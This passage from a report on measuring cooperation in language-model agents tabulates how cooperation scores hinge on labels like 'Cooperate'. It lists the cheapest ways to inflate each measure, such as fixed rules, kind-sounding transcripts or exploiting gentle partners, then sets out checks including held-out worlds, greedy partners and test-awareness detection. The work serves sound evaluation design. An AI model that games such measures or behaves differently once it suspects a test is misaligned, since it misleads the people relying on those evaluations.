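|---|---|---|---|
| Named, with actions called "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same payoffs and actions, without the name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Actions called "Circle" and "Square" | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Six random social dilemmas with neutral labels | 7–39% | 4–11% | 0–1% |

Removing the game's name made no difference, but removing the word "Cooperate" cut cooperation by roughly half or more. The models seem to have been responding to the word, which they could do without suspecting a test. Changing the labels is the cleaner comparison because the random dilemmas also had different payoffs.

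Familiarity can lower a score too. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, cooperated 2% of the time in the named game, but about half the time when the same payoffs and action labels appeared in a neutral task.

These are old open-weight models playing very simple games. When they reasoned before choosing, most of the cooperation disappeared even with the familiar words. The results therefore don't show how much current agents rely on such cues, but they do show that a perfect cooperation rate can depend on one word.

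### The cheapest way to inflate each measure

The table assumes that somebody wants a higher score and doesn't care how the agent treats others. That person may be the developer or the tester, because several measures depend on a baseline or partner that the tester chooses.

| Measure | Cheapest way to inflate it | What would expose this | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's definition of defection | Use the agent's usual behaviour as the baseline, if it is an equilibrium | Other baselines and weights | Little for a matrix, many simulations for a complex world |
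| Contributions in a money game | Always choose the highest number or the action called "cooperate" | Neutral labels, reversed scales, and partners that gain nothing | More runs of a short game |
| Behavioural label | Avoid the counted act and do harm in another way | The other agents' rewards | Almost nothing if the simulator records them |
| Group results | Give every agent the same fixed rule | Greedy partners and groups of different sizes | A few more runs per setting |
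| Selfish counterfactual | Compare the agent with an incompetent selfish one | A stronger selfish planner | Heavy computation, or impossible in open conversation |
| Average reward with varied partners | Exploit gentle partners or write a policy for each world | The partners' rewards, and unfamiliar worlds | Little for the rewards, much design work for new worlds |
| Transcript rating | Write kind reasons and friendly messages | A comparison with later actions and their effects on others | Complete records and people to check a sample |

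### Checks that make inflation harder

Held-out scenarios are best at detecting an agent that has memorised particular situations. In the Concordia contest, several entrants' agents did much worse on scenarios they hadn't seen. Melting Pot's 51 scenarios were also new to its entrants, but the entrants knew the worlds in which the scenarios took place, and the winner had a policy for each world. A tester therefore has to hold out some worlds and rules as well as some partners.

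Held-out scenarios also become less reliable as developers use them to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose a developer tests twenty equally cooperative versions, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of five points. On average, the highest score will be about nine points above that version's true level, even if nobody has seen the scenarios. The developer can correct this by testing the chosen version again on a fresh set. The agent may still recognize the new scenarios as a test, though.

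Testing an agent with **uncooperative partners** exposes fixed rules like the one for the fishery and shows whether the agent's cooperation depends on its partner. In the experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the three models that always cooperated with one another moved almost entirely to mutual defection when paired with Llama-3-8B, which defects. That response is sensible, so a tester shouldn't simply count it as a failure.

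It is hard to decide what a good response to a greedy partner would be. Fishers who cut back to make room for a greedy one preserve the lake's fish but reward the greed. *SODE* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions can stay too cooperative and become easy to exploit. A tester should therefore report both the agent's and its partners' earnings for each type of partner.

A developer can also add a second line to the rule, such as "ask for everything if the stock has fallen". Testing with more types of partner makes this harder, but the number of runs grows quickly. *CoopEval* needed more than 50,000 decisions to test six models in games that are much shorter than GovSim. Six models can form 252 different groups of five fishers, and a tester would have to run each group several times, for up to twelve simulated months each time.

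Varying the private charge for helping helps to distinguish concern for others from a habit of helping. If agents in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues had to pay for each piece of information they sent, an agent with the rule "always share" would send a piece even when the charge exceeded its value to the group. About 40 independent decisions at each charge are enough for a difference between sharing rates of 80% and 60% to equal two standard errors.

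Scarcity can serve the same purpose in a shared lake. In Rehm's experiment, the apparent benefit of letting agents make laws disappeared when the lake could no longer feed them all. A test with only the plentiful lake would have missed this. However, the costs matter only to the extent that a model treats them as real, and a series of offers that differ only in price may itself look like a test.

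Using several measures helps only if inflating one tends to lower another. GovSim has several measures, and the one-line rule gets a perfect score on all of them. A better set would include the group's catch when the agent plays with copies of itself, its partners' catch when it joins a group of other agents, and how often it helps when helping requires a smaller or larger sacrifice. An agent that always gives way would do well on its partners' catch but badly on its own catch, while an exploiter would do the reverse.

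A tester who uses several measures of cooperation has to choose them in advance and publish all the results. If each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of looking cooperative by luck, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A developer who can choose which measure to report therefore gains from having more of them. Averaging the measures into one number brings back the problem of how to weight them, as in the GovSim score that favours survival.

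Records from real use are the most direct check on whether an agent behaves differently in tests. A firm could compare how often its purchasing agent keeps promises to real suppliers with how often it does so in simulated negotiations. The comparison is fair only if the deals are similar, because real deals may offer fewer temptations to break a promise than simulated ones.

Developers already make a similar comparison for test awareness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses another model to look for statements such as "this is a test" in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rate of such statements was similar in both, except in a jailbreak evaluation, which tries to get the model to break its rules. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, so this check can reveal unrealistic tests but can't show that a test has gone unnoticed.

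Testers can also turn real records into tests by removing the end of a conversation and having the model continue it. The situation is real, but the transcript may not look natural. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after another model rewrote the last nine messages. They recommend using records from the same model family as the model being tested.

Real records also contain other people's confidential messages. Usually only the developer or the firm running the agent can access the records, so an outside tester needs permission to see a random sample instead of one the developer selected.
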